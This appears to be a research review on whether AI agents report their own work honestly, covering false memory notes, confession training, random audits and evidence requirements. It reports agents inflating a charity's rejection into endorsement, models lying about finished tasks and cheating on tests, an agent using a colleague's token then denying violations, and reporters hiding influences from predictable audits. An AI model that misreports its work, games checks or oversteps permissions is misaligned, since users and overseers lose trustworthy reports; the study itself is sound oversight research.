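The proposed correction, LUCID, lowers a stored answer's score when evidence other than the model's opinion suggests that the answer is wrong. For a database query, the warning signs include a crash, an empty result, or a search for a name that isn't in the question, which the agent may have copied from an old answer. About 90% of the queries flagged this way were wrong, but many other wrong queries were not flagged.

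| Agent | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.4% |
| Memory with the agent's own scores | 54.0% |
| Memory with LUCID's corrections | 56.9% |

Even the inflated memory was slightly better than no memory. The figures for the agents with memory are averages of only two runs. LUCID gained 1.9 points over the agent's own scores in one run and 3.9 in the other.

Regrading the answers to the factual questions with a stronger model was much less useful. The correlation between Claude Haiku's stored scores and the truth rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the answers, but to 0.81 when a checker looked up outside evidence. The regrading models tended to make the same mistakes as the original model. When three of them agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

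### False claims that survive rewriting

Many agents repeatedly rewrite their notes, which gives them a chance to correct old errors. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) followed two claims through one episode of a text-based simulation. The agent had recorded in its memory that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. It then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. When it next rewrote its memory, it corrected the location but kept the claim about the substance.

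The false claim lasted through several more rewrites, even though the agent repeatedly saw the empty pot. It eventually became vague and then vanished, but the agent never recorded that the pot was empty. The corrected location later became wrong again. Choi and colleagues picked this episode after the fact and used small models, so it can't show how common such errors are. But the claim about the pot didn't make the agent look good, so a false note evidently doesn't need to flatter the agent to last.

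Deleting a false note may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent can follow a mistaken rule, leave a record of what it did, and later derive the same rule from that record. They found associations between old and new rules that are consistent with this, but the associations don't show that the old rules caused the new ones.

Wang and colleagues also compared ways of storing experience, using three models on three sets of tasks. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task set, agents that kept their lessons alongside the raw records did worse than agents that kept only the records. Wang and colleagues propose keeping the records, writing fresh guidance for each task when it seems useful, and then discarding it. This method had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. *When Should Agents Remember?*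 (2026) similarly finds that lessons agents write one after another can accumulate errors despite short-term gains, often because the lessons are too broad.

A note can also bias later work toward pessimism. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude models wrote notes that favoured either empathy or rigour. Without notes, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of sound arguments. With the notes that favoured rigour, four of the five models did so in 46% to 65%. The notes that favoured empathy tended to make the models too kind to the user's work.

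### A refusal that became "social proof"

False claims can also pass from one agent's notes to another's. In the AI Village, a long-running project where models from several companies share a group chat and each have a computer, agents had the goal of reducing global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives declined, one writing to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

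Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that Sonnet 4.5 then reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this to mean that the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and that this gave them "social proof". The claim grew as the agents repeated it in tens of emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, though another agent had done that. Claude Haiku 4.5 said that the charity had fully adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying it globally.

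Opus 4.1 had understood its own rejection correctly. Its memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, and the software included that memory in every prompt, so Opus 4.1 had the correct information each time it wrote an email. It did not resolve the contradiction, and it had no one to answer to for it. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie or exaggerate in the Claude agents' reasoning.

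Several agents said that Heifer had endorsed the tool, but much of what they said seems to go back to a single misreading by Sonnet 4.5. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) warns that repeated observations by agents are not independent votes, and repetition may have made this claim look better supported than it was.

The case shows that a false claim can grow when its writers face no penalty, but not that a penalty would have stopped it, because the Village had no comparison group of agents who faced one. The agents were also writing promotional emails, where people often exaggerate. When they later promoted a puzzle game, most of the Claude agents began accurately but drifted from the facts after five to ten emails, even though they had no misleading claim from Sonnet 4.5 to start from. Gemini 2.5 Pro also faced no penalty, and its seven emails were truthful, although seven may be too few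 for the same drift to appear.

The agents tried to send about 300 unsolicited emails in two weeks, for the tool and the game together. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. The people running the Village have since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

### Does a wrong note eventually fail?

One could reply that agents don't need a separate penalty for wrong notes, because a wrong note will eventually cause trouble. If a note says step 4 works when it doesn't, the next session will discover the error if it reruns the tests.

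But the next session may not rerun the tests, and if it does, it may misread the failure. An agent that has read that step 4 passed is likely to look for the fault in step 5. Even if it finds the real fault, it may fix the code without correcting the note, and the model itself doesn't change. The false claim about Heifer was tested even less, because when a charity ignored the email, the agents had no reason to suspect the claim.

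The most convincing way to trace a failure to a note is to remove the suspect sentence and rerun the task. Chu did this by restoring the software to the moment of compaction and replacing false statements with neutral filler. In one task, a colleague had approved renaming a folder and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary was still based on the approval. Across two sets of runs with false permissions, replacing the false sentences cut unauthorized actions from 24 of 120 runs to 7. Chu combined these two sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 of 48 to 11. Replacing false restrictions had no significant effect in the main planned test. This may be partly because removing a false rule did not give the successor the fact it lacked, such as where it was allowed to publish.

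Users rarely have both a saved copy of the agent's exact situation and the time to run it again. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler comparison, based on 355 failures by agents with memory on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without it. A judge model compared each failure with a successful run to find where they diverged. It traced 52% of the failures to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 20% of all the failures, and in most of the other failures traced to memory, the agent had misused a valid lesson or applied it too widely. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 48%, and some of those may have been chance, since agents act differently from run to run.

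Lee and colleagues then built WikiTrace, a memory that links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full transcript. They instruct the agent to open these sources when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. In the booking example, the agent in the next session could follow the note "tests pass" to the test output and see the failure.

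Across eight sets of tasks, agents with WikiTrace, which links lessons to their sources, scored 90.2 on average. Agents with the same lessons but no links scored 87.0, and agents without memory scored 79.5. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the failure rate was 4.5% with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the lessons alone. Some of these failures happen by chance, since the agent failed 9.7% of the same tasks when it was rerun without memory. The agents with WikiTrace were also told to check the links, which may account for some of the improvement. They opened the sources in only 22% of runs on easy text-based tasks and 44% on hard ones.

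WikiTrace also started from runs that the benchmark had already marked as successes or failures. An agent on a real project would often have to mark its own runs. If it marked wrong work as correct as often as the agent in the database test did, it would not know which lessons came from failed runs and would have less reason to open the evidence against them.

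## Can honest reporting be trained or enforced without personal stakes?

A link from a note to the transcript can help a later reader find an error, but only after the agent has written it. Personal stakes are supposed to make the writer careful beforehand. Developers and researchers have looked for ways to get the same effect in agents that have nothing to lose. Some change what training rewards, and others check reports against evidence that the agent doesn't control.

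### Rewarding agents for admitting failure

Suppose an agent in training has to add card payments to the booking website but has no access to the payment company's system. Whoever set the task knows that the agent can't finish it, so if the agent reports that payments work, the grader can mark the claim as false without looking at the code. In the earlier formula for when a false claim benefits the agent, the chance of detection d is then close to 1, so even a small reward for admitting the task is unfinished makes honesty the better choice.

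After o3 claimed to have done things it had not done, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks the model could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. The GPT-5 system card describes programming jobs that needed missing hardware or network access, or that were far too large for the model. OpenAI also disabled tools the model needed and removed important information from some requests.

OpenAI then measured how often each model's response misrepresented its reasoning or actions.

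| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

In the programming test, GPT-5 did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. But these tests closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside test that includes unanswerable questions, where GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, compared with 44% for o3. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on broken tools, yet Guo and colleagues found that it hid most of its failures when only a download tool was missing.

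The wording of the task also mattered. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes a test in which the model can falsify a log. GPT-5 acted deceptively in 3.4% of runs when its instructions only stated a goal, and in 21% when they added that nothing else mattered. In 48% of samples across Apollo's tests, GPT-5 reasoned about how the task would be graded, so some of its honesty may depend on expecting a grader who values honesty.

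Later models have shown other problems. When OpenAI repeated the deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking, it added tests for two habits it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible might not remove a habit like that.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 in programming tasks, though still rarely. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on real coding tasks from its own employees, and the misbehaviour included lying to users. The highest rate in OpenAI's chart was about 0.25% of tasks. The Decoder reports that METR, which tested the model independently, found more cheating than in any other publicly tested model. The model also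 tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

The 0.25% does not show an improvement on GPT-5's 17%, because every task in the earlier test contained an obstacle and most ordinary tasks don't. If an agent got stuck in 2% of ordinary tasks and misreported one in eight of those, it would misreport 0.25% of all tasks. In OverclaimBench, where every task was feasible, the GPT-5.6 models wrote misleading reports on nearly all the reviews they left incomplete. If OpenAI trained them as it had trained GPT-5, learning to admit that a task was impossible did not teach them to admit that they had left a feasible task unfinished.

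The most serious weakness of this method is that the grader knows the truth only because the developer built the obstacle, so it can't detect when an agent decides on its own to skip a file. The method could also make a model give up too easily. If a broken tool in training always meant that the task was hopeless, the model might stop at the first error message even when another tool would work. Training would therefore need some obstacles that the agent can get around. The published AbstentionBench figures don't measure this problem, since they cover only questions that the model should have declined.

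### Confessions

A confession can cover ordinary tasks as well as impossible ones, because it doesn't depend on a built-in obstacle. After the model gives its main answer, the software sends a message asking for a report on that answer. According to OpenAI, the model must list all the instructions and aims the answer should have met, assess whether it met each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate grader scores only this report, for completeness and accuracy. Training applies each score only to the text it was given for, so an admission doesn't lower the main answer's score.

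In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making the lengths match, which might satisfy a grader that doesn't count the words. In its confession, it listed the word counts as an instruction it had not followed.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That share includes cases where the model behaved well, so a user can't infer from it how likely the model is to admit a particular failure. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in only a tenth, it would have failed to confess to 44%.

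#### When the grader is easy to fool

OpenAI also trained a model using a weaker model to grade both its main answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit this grader in its main answers, which got higher accuracy scores from the weak grader but lower ones from a stronger grader. The confessions became more accurate over the same training run, and by the end they included nearly all the model's failures to follow instructions.

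This result supports the argument by Barak and colleagues that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to score well on a confession. The same weak grader could have accepted false confessions, but the model mostly learned to give true ones. The result also shows that honest confessions do not make the main answer honest. An agent's ordinary report is part of its main output, so the agent could still write "all tests pass" there and admit only in its confession that one test fails. A user would learn about the failing test only if the software was set up to request the confession and display it.

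#### A small reproduction

A blogger, abhishuoza, repeated the word-count experiment with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The model had to write five sentences of specified lengths and put each sentence's word count in brackets. A weaker model graded the answers, but a program that counted the words graded the confessions. After 100 training steps, the model's confessions had become more honest, although it still got all five lengths right only 10% of the time and usually put the requested number in the brackets, whatever the real length.

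This only partly supports OpenAI's result. A program checked the confessions by counting the words, and no confession could fool it, so the experiment did not test whether confessions would still be honest when their grader is also weak. The small model also never discovered the bracket trick on its own. The misleading labels appeared only because the instructions asked for word counts.

The confessions stayed honest when other instructions mentioned a reviewer who liked confident answers, or warned that failed answers would count against the model. But when an instruction told the model always to claim full compliance, it admitted only about 3% of its failures. Developers would therefore need to prevent users, or text that an agent reads while working, from changing the request for a confession.

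#### Errors the model hasn't noticed

A model can't confess to an error it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI found that unnoticed errors and ambiguous instructions accounted for almost all missed confessions. In further tests on models without confession training, abhishuoza found that most incorrect confessions disappeared when the model had to number every word before confessing. Larger models were more likely to do this check without being told. The corresponding remedy for an agent that mistakenly believes a program works is to run the program again before confessing.

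Models can also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) includes a test in which Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four bad or unusual habits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of relevant questions, though nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of the admissions may have been true, since models can invent citations without being trained to. But suppose an agent failed at 10 of 100 jobs, confessed to all 10, and also confessed falsely to 20% of the other 90. It would make 18 false confessions, so most of its confessions would be false, and users might stop reading them.

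*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises another objection to confession training. Even though the two scores are separate, the training adjusts the same internal numbers that produce the main answers, so it could make those answers worse. The paper instead puts the honest reporter in a small add-on. The software switches the add-on off while the model works on the main answer, so training the add-on can't change that answer.

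### Which reports to check

A developer who can't inspect every report has to choose which ones to check, and an obvious rule is to follow up whatever a report presents as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a rule can reward a model for leaving things out. The paper studies explanations of answers rather than reports of work. A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced the answer. If the question is which of two candidates a manager will hire, the parts might include the candidates' race, qualifications and punctuality.

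An auditor can test a rating by changing one part of the question several times and counting how often the answer changes. The model then loses points equal to the squared gap between its rating and the auditor's estimate. If Δ is the true influence and the auditor makes n changes, a rating of p loses, on average,

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The first term is the penalty for a wrong rating. The second is a penalty due to chance, which even an honest model incurs because a few changes give only a rough estimate.

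Suppose a part's true influence is 0.5 and the auditor makes three changes. If the auditor checks the part, an honest rating of 0.5 loses about 0.08 points and a false rating of 0 loses about 0.33. Now suppose the auditor would check the part 30% of the time if it were rated honestly, for an average loss of 0.025. If the auditor checks parts in proportion to their ratings, a part rated 0 is never checked, so hiding the influence loses nothing and is the better choice. If the auditor also checks the part 10% of the time whatever its rating, hiding the influence loses about 0.033 on average, and honesty is again the better choice.

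Zhang and colleagues used 4,000 measured cases to calculate the best ratings for a simulated reporter whose only goal was to maximize its expected score. The reporter rated every influence truthfully when the checks did not depend on its ratings, but when they did, it set 36.9% of the influences to zero and reported the rest truthfully. Making just 10% of the checks independent of the ratings brought truthful reporting back to about 98% without adding checks. A bonus for each influence mentioned led the reporter to exaggerate the influence of parts that didn't matter.

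Real models followed these incentives much less closely. The researchers gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a list of possible reports to choose from. When the list showed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always hid the influences under the first rule and told the truth under the independent rule. But the instructions told them to pick the highest number, so this result shows little beyond their ability to read the list. When the researchers described the rule without showing the rewards, the models chose the truthful report much less often. In repeated rounds with feedback, their behaviour moved in the predicted direction, most clearly in the two strongest models.

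Training could have a stronger effect than these tests suggest, because reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores well, even if the model never identifies the reason. Suppose a developer investigates only the runs in which an agent admits a problem, and lowers the score for every fault found. Agents that don't report their problems will avoid investigation, so training will make this omission more common. To prevent this, the developer could randomly select some runs to investigate before reading the reports.

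Random checks are better for measuring a model than for protecting any one user. If a developer checks 10% of runs, it has about a 90% chance of catching at least one of 22 false reports. But each false report still has a 90% chance of going unchecked, and then the user who relies on it gets no warning. The check also has to use evidence other than the agent's own account, especially if a model does the checking, since confident closing messages have misled model judges.

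### Requiring evidence for each claim

Evidence requirements can apply to every report, so they could protect the user who receives it. The simplest kind is an instruction to the model. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested one called an evidence contract, which requires the model to divide its report into four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Six models were given 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because it timed out or an attachment was missing. People judged 3,600 responses.

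With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and the evidence contract reduced it to 0.8%. The judges also rated 98.8% of responses as useful with the contract, compared with 74.9% under ordinary instructions.

Most of the false claims came from a few kinds of request. The three models tested first made false claims 85% of the time when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and almost never when the user was neutral or in a hurry. Requests for fixed answers made up a fifth of the tasks but produced about 60% of these models' false claims. The contract may have helped mainly by giving the model a place to report the failure, much as removing the fixed format did in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. Every task had failed, so a model that always reported failure would have got a perfect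 score, and the study can't show whether the contract makes agents deny real successes.

#### When the agent itself is at fault

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tried a paraphrase of the contract in a harder situation. Their agents had to report on their work after taking an action without permission, such as deploying software with a colleague's personal key. To report honestly, they had to admit their own wrongdoing, not just describe a problem they had run into. A model compared each report with the log and counted it as false if anything in it conflicted with the log.

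| Model | Pairs of reports | False without the contract | False with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, first test | 110 | 83% | 33% |
| Muse Glimmer, second test | 151 | 80% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8 | 36 | 58% | 47% |
| Gemma-4 | 480 | 6% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 295 | 16% | 42% |

The contract helped Muse a great deal and made gpt-oss worse. In one case, gpt-oss had used a colleague's personal access token. Its ordinary report didn't mention whose token it was, which counted as an omission. Under the contract, it had to fill in the limitation field, and wrote that no step had encountered "policy-violations or errors". Some of the increase for gpt-oss may therefore be omissions that turned into false statements. A reader would be worse off, because a false assurance is more likely than silence to stop them from checking.

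The model may not have detected that it had broken a rule. Fayyazi and colleagues tested how well a simple program could read the decisive fact, such as whether the agent had permission, from each model's internal activity. Muse scored 0.94 and gpt-oss 0.03, and the contract helped more in models with higher scores. That fits the limit on confessions, since a model can't fill in the limitation field correctly if it hasn't detected the limitation. But the pattern comes from only four models, and a low score could also mean that the program failed to find the information.

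Even Muse didn't clearly improve in every test. In another experiment, it kept working after the violation before writing its report. The contract raised the share of candid reports from 19% to 45%, but false reports fell only from 31 to 29 per 100 violations. Fayyazi and colleagues had planned the comparison of false reports in advance, and the difference could easily be chance. The 0.8% from the first study therefore applies to visible tool failures, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate when an agent has to admit its own violation.

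#### Enforcing the requirement

An agent can fill in an evidence field with anything, so a stricter approach is for software to block claims that lack support. *PRIME* (2026) compares the two approaches. The researchers specified which checks would justify each conclusion an agent might report. A basic agent had a 13.0% rate of unsupported conclusions. An agent that could see the requirements and a record of its own checks had a higher rate, 26.7%, and reported 67 conclusions even though every way of supporting them had already failed a check. When the software blocked unsupported conclusions, the rate fell to zero.

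The software blocked exactly what the researchers were counting, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. The more useful finding is that showing the agent its requirements wasn't enough. Blocking also depends on well-written requirements. The software will reject true claims if the requirements are too strict and approve false ones if they are too loose.

For the booking website, the software could accept the note "all tests pass" only if the log shows that every test passed after the last edit. The agent's last test run had two failures and came before its last edit, so the software would reject the note.

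The evidence must also match the wording of the claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, and kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The line was real, but it showed only that the linter had finished without changing anything, and the files could still contain errors. Yang and colleagues suggest showing the line next to the claim so a reader can see the gap. They also want a correction to name the claim it replaces, so readers don't have to guess which earlier statements still hold.

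Evidence for each claim doesn't reveal what an agent leaves out. An agent given 240 files could prove that it read 150 and never mention the other 90. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) proposes making omissions visible by fixing in advance the set of items that a record must cover. With a list of all 240 files, the software can mark the 90 as unread even if the agent never mentions them.

### Checking the result directly

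Some claims can be checked without the agent's account. To find out whether the booking form works, a program can open the website, make a test booking and look for it in the database. A similar check would have shown that the airline's customer in Advani's example never received the $686 refund. The program shouldn't read the agent's report first, and the agent shouldn't be able to change the program or the record the program checks.

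The final state is the strongest evidence where it is available, but it covers only part of a typical report. A working booking form doesn't prove that the agent checked the website's security, and a finished review doesn't show which files the agent opened. Someone has to compare claims about what the agent did with the transcript. The final state and the transcript may both fail to settle a claim such as "the design is easy to maintain", so an expert will have to look at the code.

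Someone must also decide in advance what a finished job looks like. If the test booking uses one date and one room, a website that can book only that date will pass. An agent trained on that check could learn to satisfy it without building a working website, just as the programs in Wen and colleagues' experiments learned to pass simple tests.

### How these methods compare with human accountability

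People tend to think more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. In most of the experiments on agents, researchers asked for honesty only at the end. In both tests of the evidence contract, the tool had already failed or the agent had already broken the rule when the instruction arrived, so the contract could improve the report but couldn't make the agent run a missing test or ask for permission in time. A better comparison with people would be to tell some agents about the contract before they start, and to count both the tests they run and the false claims they make.

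A confession's audience also differs from the one Lerner and Tetlock recommend, because the model can learn exactly what the grader rewards, which is an honest admission. This helps if the grader can recognize honesty. But a grader that is better at confirming faults than at confirming good work could teach the model to admit too much, just as a hopeful manager encourages good news. Developers would need to count false confessions as carefully as missing ones.

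Confessions come closest to the open hospital wards in Edmondson's study, where nurses could talk about errors without humiliation. That protection can disappear if a developer later lowers the score of every answer whose confession admits a fault, because a model that hides its faults will then score higher. The developer could avoid this by using the confessions to find common faults, then training against those faults with a check based on the transcript.

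Random audits could produce error rates like those the radiologists got from Adcock's charts. A person who signs an agent's report could use these rates to decide which claims to check before signing.

None of the training results above concerns notes that agents write for themselves. OpenAI rewarded honest replies and confessions, and nobody has shown that the effect extends to progress files. Software checks are easier to extend to these notes. A program can compare a claim such as "all tests pass" with the log whenever the agent saves a file, whether the next reader will be a user or another session of the same agent.
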